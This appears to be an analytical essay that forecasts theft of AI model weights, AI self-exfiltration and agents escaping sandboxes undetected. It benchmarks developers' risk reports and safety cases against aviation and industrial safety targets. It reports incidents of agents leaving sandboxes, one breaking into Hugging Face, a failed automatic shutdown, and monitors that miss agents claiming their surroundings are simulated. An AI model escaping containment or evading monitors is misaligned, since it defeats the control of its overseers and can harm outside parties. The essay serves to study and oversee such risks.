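| Forecast | Event | Stated chance | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll in Dean | State theft from a US company before 2030 | Over 50%, for those who agreed | Over 13% |
| Metaculus | Any theft or leak before 2030 | 65% | 19% |
| Manifold, market price | Announced theft by the end of 2026 | 41% | 56% |
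| Manifold, one automated trader | The same | 18% | 26% |
| Manifold, Russia | Attributed theft before 2030 | 50% | 16% |

The Russian market should have little influence on a forecast, because its 50% price probably reflects low trading volume. Any theft that satisfies its terms would also be a theft from a frontier developer, so it must be less likely than a theft from a frontier developer by anyone. A price of 50% would make sense only if Russia were behind most of the thefts people expect and someone usually proved it.

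### A forecast of weight theft in 2027

The forecast is the probability that someone obtains, without permission, a complete copy of a closed frontier model's weights from at least one of five developers during 2027, whether or not anyone finds out. The starting point is the record of 15 developer-years without a known theft. With the Jeffreys prior, that record gives a 13% chance of at least one theft in the next five developer-years.

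**Adjusting for detection.** Thefts by states are the hardest to notice. Jeffrey compared target lists in leaked US National Security Agency records with public disclosures and concluded that most state attacks never come to light. National security experts told RAND much the same. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests training a model to respond to a secret passphrase, so that its developer can test a suspected copy. This works if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but not if a government runs it in private. If half of all thefts come to light, the 15 developer-years without a known theft count as 7.5, and the chance of theft rises to 23%.

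A forecast based on past rates has to be adjusted for changes in security, and the Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* gives reasons to expect both better and worse security. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of the newspaper's sources. In October US prosecutors charged an engineer at the company with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge doesn't concern weights, but if it is true, someone inside a leading developer was willing to spy on it.

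Demand for stolen weights could also change. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights have little resale value if models that anyone can download are only a few months behind. He considers an unreleased model a more attractive target. A developer that keeps its best model private for longer may therefore give thieves a stronger reason to steal it.

The table combines the two adjustments. It uses the Jeffreys prior and assumes that the 15 developer-years came from five companies over the past three years.

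| Trend in the theft rate | All thefts come to light | Half do | A quarter do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 12 months | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Constant | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 32% | 45% | 58% |

A forecaster who expects half of thefts to come to light, and gives a 40% weight to a constant rate and 30% each to improvement and decline, gets a 24% chance of a theft in 2027. Changing only the weights could move this anywhere from 6% to 45%. The weights are a judgement, and improvement and decline get equal weight because there is little evidence about which is stronger.

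If the theft rate is constant and half of thefts come to light, the flat prior gives 40% instead of 23%, and the lightly weighted prior based on source-code thefts gives 17%.

The 24% is close to the yearly chances in the Metaculus question and the workshop poll. This is mild support at best, since those forecasts date from 2024 and some participants had probably thought about the same few leaks. Another check is to estimate the number of attempts and how often they succeed. If each developer has a 20% chance of facing a serious state operation in 2027, and each operation has a 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 23%. But halving both guesses gives 6% and doubling both gives 67%, so the agreement is mostly luck.

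The chance of an announced theft is much lower. Suppose developers detect half of the thefts in 2027 before the year ends and announce half of those. The chance that a theft happens and becomes public in 2027 is then about 24% × 50% × 50% = 6%. The assumed share of thefts that become public is 25%, lower than the 50% for the past record, because older thefts have had more time to surface. A market that also counted earlier thefts announced in 2027 should trade somewhat higher.

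#### Self-exfiltration and spies

Most of the 24% concerns theft by people. For the leading US developer in the AI 2027 scenario, Dean put the chance that an AI system could copy itself out at under 1% in December 2026, 4% in August 2027 and 30% in December 2027. The steep rise depends on the scenario's assumption that AI becomes far better than any human team at hacking during 2027. A forecaster who doubts that assumption should use a much lower figure for December 2027. These figures are the chances that an escape attempt would succeed, and a model that could escape might not try.

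Spies are a more familiar route to stolen weights. In a January 2025 poll of ten people, also in Dean's forecast, the average estimate was a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project selected staff to avoid this. If the risk is independent for each researcher, that is about one in 280 per person. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 people close to its weights would have three or four compromised staff on average, though each would still need a way to copy terabytes unnoticed.

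### A forecast of sandbox failures in 100,000 runs

A hypothetical developer plans 100,000 agent runs next year and wants to know how often an agent will do harm outside its sandbox without the monitoring detecting it. The percentages below are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Assumed share | Runs left | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | – | 100,000 | The developer's own plans |
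| The sandbox has an open path | 0.1% | 100 | No developer has published a rate |
| The task has no permitted solution | 10% | 10 | No model had ever solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks |
| The model acts harmfully | 30% | 3 | About 30% for two recent Claude models in a simulated hacking exercise |
| Monitoring misses it | 10% | 0.3 | Mixed: Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about half of one model's actions during an attack and only 1% of another's, but the company says its newer monitors reliably catch such behaviour |

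The expected number of missed events is 0.3. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 26%.

#### Using the right conditional chances

The percentages can be multiplied only if each one applies to the runs that remain after the previous steps. The 30%, for instance, must come from runs where the agent had an open path and no permitted solution. Using the model's rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary office work instead would make the result far too low.

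The same mistake is easy to make with monitoring. A monitor may miss 10% of a varied set of harmful actions but 50% of those in which the agent insists that its surroundings are simulated. If agents that leave their sandbox usually reason that way, 50% is the correct miss rate to use, and the chance of a missed event rises to 78%.

Open paths and impossible tasks may also occur together, because a hurried engineer is likely to make both mistakes. If 50% of the runs with an open path have no permitted solution, instead of 10%, the expected number of events is again 1.5.

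#### Varying each assumption

The next table changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Factor | Low and high values | Expected missed events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.03 to 3 | 3% to 95% |
| Open path | 0.01% to 1% | 0.03 to 3 | 3% to 95% |
| No permitted solution | 2% to 50% | 0.06 to 1.5 | 6% to 78% |
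| Harmful action | 12% to 82% | 0.12 to 0.82 | 11% to 56% |
| Missed by monitoring | 1% to 99% | 0.03 to 3 | 3% to 95% |

The values for harmful action are the lowest and highest rates of severe harm among the Claude models in Anthropic's hacking exercise. They differ by a factor of seven, but the share of sandboxes with an open path affects the forecast more because it could plausibly vary by a factor of 100. Developers have published far more about model behaviour than about how often sandboxes have gaps, so auditing sandboxes would probably improve this forecast more than another behavioural test.

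Setting every factor to its worst value would exaggerate the uncertainty, since the forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about everything. Suppose the number of runs is certain, and the forecaster is 90% sure that each of the four percentages is correct to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the forecaster can be 90% sure that the product is correct to within a factor of 3<sup>√4</sup> = 9, compared with 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 if every percentage took its worst value. The 90% range for expected events is then about 0.03 to 2.7.

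This uncertainty also raises the overall forecast, because values above the best guesses can add far more risk than values below them can remove. Averaging the chance of at least one event over the whole range gives about 35%, compared with 26% from the best guesses alone.

#### When open paths share a cause

So far, each run has had an independent 0.1% chance of an open path. In practice, many runs share a configuration, so a gap in it exposes all of them. The next table applies the 0.1% chance to each configuration instead and leaves the other percentages unchanged.

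| Runs that share a configuration | Chance of at least one missed event | Average number of events, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 300 |

The expected number of events is 0.3 in every row. Sharing a configuration lowers the chance of having any events in a year, but increases the number to expect if there are any. A developer that looks only at the chance of at least one event would conclude that a single template is 260 times safer than separate ones. An insurer or a regulator might prefer separate templates, because 300 events in one year could do more damage than the developer can repair.

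Monitoring failures can also share a cause. If 1,000 runs share each configuration, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing every harmful run in an exposed configuration and otherwise catches them all, the chance of any missed event falls from 9% to 1%. But when events are missed, their average number rises from 3.3 to 30.

When failures share a cause, the developer can also prevent later ones by fixing that cause at the first alarm. If a gap exposes 1,000 runs, about 30 will turn harmful, and a monitor with an independent 90% chance of catching each one should raise an alarm early. If the runs take place one after another and the developer closes the gap at the first alarm, the monitor will miss an average of about 0.1 harmful runs, instead of the 3 it would miss if the gap stayed open. This doesn't work if all 1,000 runs take place at once, or if staff miss or ignore the alarm, as happened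 at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It equals (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

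One year without a theft gives almost no evidence about which forecaster was right. If 2027 passes without a theft, a forecast of 24% scores 0.058 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.003, where lower is better. If there is a theft, they score 0.578 and 0.903. Even if 24% is exactly right, the 5% forecaster will have the better score in about three years out of four, and it would take roughly 50 years for the 24% forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

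A forecast can score well on one question and still mislead when applied to a similar case. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public by 2023. The final community forecast was 1%, which scored very well when the question resolved No. Two months later LLaMA, Meta's next restricted release, leaked. Meta had shared both models with approved researchers, and anyone who had applied the 1% forecast to LLaMA would have been badly surprised.

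Metaculus averages its baseline score over the life of a question, so the community's score on that question also reflects its earlier forecasts. Scoring only the last forecast before a deadline rewards people for noticing that time has nearly run out. A constant forecast of 1% would have earned about 99 points. The community earned 72.6, about the same as a constant forecast of 17%.

Undetected thefts are a harder problem because nobody can score a forecast of them when the year ends. A forecaster can publish a second forecast for an event people will be able to observe, such as an announced theft. The 24% chance of any theft should appear with the 6% chance of an announced theft, which is the only one of the two forecasts that people can score in January 2028.

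The individual steps of a sandbox forecast are easier to score than the final result. The worked example predicts 100 runs with an open path, 10 of which have no permitted solution, and 2.7 harmful runs that the monitoring catches. A developer can compare these numbers with its logs within months, long before it has enough missed harmful runs to estimate their rate.

### Revising it

New evidence should change the step of the forecast it concerns. If the developer's monitoring catches nine harmful runs instead of the expected 2.7, and it still misses 10%, there were probably about ten in total. The expected number of missed runs is then one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If an audit also finds that the monitoring misses 30%, nine caught runs imply about 13 in total and about four missed, so at least one missed run is almost certain.

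For weight theft, the gamma formula gives the size of the revision. If the theft rate is constant and half of thefts become known, the forecast for 2027 is 23%. Another year without a known theft would lower the next forecast to 18%, while one known theft would raise it to 46%. Publishing both numbers in advance makes it harder for forecasters to explain away a theft or to treat one year without a known theft as proof of safety.

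The forecast needs revising when exposure changes, even if nothing goes wrong. If a sixth company starts to hold closed frontier weights at the beginning of 2027, the 23% forecast rises to 25%. If the developer in the sandbox example doubles its planned runs to 200,000, the chance of a missed event rises from 26% to 45%.

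## How low a rate is low enough, and how developers argue for it

A 26% chance that an agent does undetected harm outside its sandbox next year may be tolerable if the harm is a few stray queries to a chatbot, but not if it could be an attack on a hospital. To set a tolerable rate, engineers in other industries decide how often harm of a given size is acceptable, then divide that frequency among all the occasions on which the harm could occur.

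### Targets in aviation and industry

American and European aviation rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". In their guidance, regulators interpret this as less than one per billion flight hours. Airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about 10% of these. For new designs to do no worse, system faults must cause no more than one accident per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that about 100 different faults could each destroy the aircraft, so the limit for each is one per billion hours. The limit for a fault that could kill only a few people on board is one per 10 million hours.

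The industrial standard IEC 61508 has separate limits for equipment that works continuously and equipment that acts only in an emergency. A sandbox is the first kind, and a system that shuts down an escaped agent is the second. At the standard's strictest level, the first kind may fail dangerously at most once per 100 million hours and the second at most once in 10,000 emergencies. At the loosest level, the limits are once per 100,000 hours and once in ten emergencies.

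Britain's workplace safety regulator also considers who bears the risk. It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for the public because they did not choose the risk. Companies such as Hugging Face are in the same position as the public because they had no part in OpenAI's tests.

Some people think no rate of harm to outsiders is tolerable. The security researcher Sean Heelan argued that developers should train agents only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and replies that some interference is acceptable if the developer can and does pay for all the damage. That argument would not extend to unlimited damage. A record without incidents could not prove the guarantee Heelan wants, but his position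 is a reason to remove an agent's internet access rather than monitor how the agent uses it.

### Fifteen billion clean runs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimise such risks, but does not specify a tolerable rate.

The British regulator considers the risk from a site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. If the allowed rate falls in proportion as deaths rise, an accident that kills 5,000 people should happen at most once in 500,000 years. Dutch policy has used a stricter rule, under which a hundred times as many deaths requires a rate 10,000 times lower.

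The tolerable escape rate per run is then

tolerable harms per year / (runs per year × chance that an escape causes the harm).

Suppose a developer does 10 million runs a year and one escape in 1,000 ends in severe harm. Under the proportional rule, it can tolerate one escape in 5 billion runs. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 15 billion independent runs without an escape.

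| Chance that an escape ends in severe harm | Tolerable escapes | Clean runs needed | Time at 10 million runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 years | 15 billion | 1,500 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 years | 150 million | 15 years |
| 1 in a million | 2 a year | 15 million | 1.5 years |

Running more agents does not shorten the wait, because a developer that does ten times as many runs collects evidence ten times as fast but has a limit per run that is ten times stricter. The developer can save time by testing agents inside a second, closed sandbox, where an escape harms nobody. It can also make escapes less dangerous, for example by keeping passwords and network connections out of an escaped agent's reach.

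The chance that an escape ends in severe harm therefore matters as much as the escape rate, but there is very little evidence about it. Ten escapes without severe harm would show only that the chance is below about 26%.

Aircraft makers also cannot wait a billion hours to show that an aircraft meets the target, so regulators accept an analysis of the design, supported by tests of its parts, as evidence. This kind of argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

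### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that its models act against their developer's intentions. They cover much more than containment. Self-exfiltration is one of eight routes to catastrophe that the company analysed in February 2026, and another is poisoning the training data of future models.

| Published | Subject | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
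| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | February to July 2026 | Low |

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) based their assessment on Opus 4's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. They called the document a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have met a limit set in advance, so a reader who agrees that the risk is "very low" may still not know whether it is low enough.

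Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates the kinds of evidence more clearly: what the company had learned from earlier models, tests for dangerous goals and for an ability to deceive the testers, and safeguards, including monitoring and security controls. The report also rates the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second rating matters for setting a tolerable rate, because several developers that each stay within a limit can exceed it together.

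The report's summary gives risk levels in words, with no number of runs and no detection probability. A footnote does quantify how bad the sabotage that concerns Anthropic could be, as a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but not how likely such sabotage is. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test can justify a higher risk if the benefits are larger, whereas an aviation target doesn't depend on how useful the aircraft is.

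#### Weeks without a major incident

METR reviewed both assessments and agreed with them overall. In its review of the case for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

Arguing from a failure-free record like this is reasonable for failures that are common and easy to see. It is much weaker for sabotage, whose effects might not appear for months. METR's review dates from March 2026, two months after an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine during a test. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August. It was far from a catastrophe and happened before the model's release, so it does not refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that a serious failure can happen during a few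 weeks in which nobody notices one.

#### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for Mythos Preview. It judged them tolerable for that model but not for much more capable ones. By August it had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

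The report's higher rating is better read as a judgement about the months before 15 July than as a response to the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed. The report appeared two weeks after that disclosure, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says its coverage ended on 15 July, eight days before the company began the search that found the incidents. On 31 August, Anthropic said it would write more about its defences in its next risk report.

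The August report also raised the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. ai.rud.is describes this change as retroactive, which suggests that an earlier rating had relied on the faulty filter. An assessment based on how a safeguard is designed also needs evidence that the safeguard is working as designed.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

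OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

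The technical part of a case covers how training shapes the model's behaviour, how sandboxes contain it and how monitors watch it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Under the guidelines, developers should have partly trained models attack the sandbox and every service they could reach, then close any gaps this exposes.

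The review procedure is stricter than a risk report's. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent with an independent assessment of the risk. The senior leaders who review the case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case. Under such a rule, the discovery that agents had got online through OpenAI's package server could have stopped training in May 2026 until engineers had fixed the server and reviewed the case again.

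#### Figures for the monitors

The guidelines call for monitors with "high recall", meaning that they catch a large share of harmful actions, but neither press account gives a number. A developer could meet the requirement with 80% recall or 99.9%, although the first monitor would miss 200 times as many harmful actions as the second.

OpenAI has published how quickly its monitors reacted in two cases. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and over 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the real September escape, the alert took 15 minutes. These figures are useful, but they measure delay in two cases the monitors caught, which is not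 enough to estimate the share of escapes the monitors would miss.

An alert also has to stop the agent. Under the guidelines, the agent should be paused automatically if nobody responds in time, but the automatic shutdown failed in the September escape, eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines. A numerical safety case would need failure rates for both the monitor and the pause, and an estimate of how often they fail together.

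#### Barriers, tests and outside checks

By November OpenAI was emphasizing the design of its barriers more. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape. If OpenAI published how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, outsiders could calculate a failure rate for each barrier.

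Tests can still miss failures that appear in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

Outsiders will examine part of the argument. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

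- **Training:** it did not reward subversion.
- **Tests:** strong tests and simulated attacks do not produce it.
- **Past experience:** models have not attempted it during internal use.
- **Detection:** the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about past experience depends on the claim about detection. Apollo plans to publish both, along with its methods and limitations, so its reports could supply the figures the developers' summaries lack.

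| Document | Past experience | Tests | Design of barriers | Exposure or detection figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot, October 2025 | Not separate in the summary | Abilities and behaviour of Opus 4 | Formal and informal safeguards | None in the summary |
| Anthropic's report, February 2026 | Earlier models | Goals, deception and sabotage | Monitoring and security controls | None in the summary |
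| OpenAI's proposal, September 2026 | Earlier training runs and incidents | Alignment tests and attacks on the sandbox | Layered containment, monitoring, automatic pause | "High recall", without a number in press accounts |

### Turning "no examples" into a bound

In August, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and, for those run inside its own sandbox tooling, "found no examples" of a model breaking the boundary to reach external resources. This result could support an estimate of the failure rate, but the statement doesn't give the number of runs or the probability that the search would detect a breach.

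Suppose the search covered 200,000 runs. The table adds one piece of information at a time, using invented figures.

| Information added | 95% upper bound on escapes per run |
|---|---|
| 200,000 runs, with perfect detection | 1 in 67,000 |
| The monitors catch half of all escapes | 1 in 33,000 |
| The runs used 50 configurations, with a similarity of 0.01 within each | About 1 in 800 |

Anthropic could count the runs and configurations from its logs, and estimate the monitors' detection probability by planting simulated escapes among the transcripts. It would still have to judge how similar the runs are, and that judgement affects the bound most here, so Anthropic would do better to publish bounds for several degrees of similarity.

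The bound would also need a precise definition of failure. The same search found misconfigurations that models had used, so the count of failures may not be zero if it includes open paths. "External resources" could mean anything outside the sandbox or only systems outside the company. Under the narrower reading, a model that broke into Anthropic's own servers but went no further would not count as a failure.

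Finally, the bound would cover only runs and models like those Anthropic searched, so readers would need to know what they were.

### Words or numbers

Verbal risk levels are hard to check because people read them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Similarly, if "very low" in Anthropic's April rating covers everything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could have risen a hundredfold without changing the rating.

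Numerical estimates are easier to compare than verbal ones, but for rare events they are hardly easier to check against outcomes. They can also give weak assumptions undeserved authority. The widely read summary of the 1975 American reactor study compared the danger from nuclear plants with that from meteorites. Readers might have been less sure of the summary if it had just called the danger "low". Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

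The calculations behind that summary were still valuable. They had identified small leaks and operator errors as important routes to a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers could also check and correct each step of the calculation, which they could not have done with a single word.

Aviation uses both approaches. It sets numerical targets for aircraft systems, but its main software standard gives no failure rate for software because the available methods of estimating one were not trusted. Developers of critical software have to follow stricter procedures instead. An AI developer could likewise decline to state a probability of catastrophe.

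That would not justify withholding the number of runs, the number of sandbox configurations or the share of planted failures that monitors caught. These are measurements, so the objection to weak assumptions mostly does not apply to them. A developer could publish them beside the words "very low" and let others calculate what rate the record supports.
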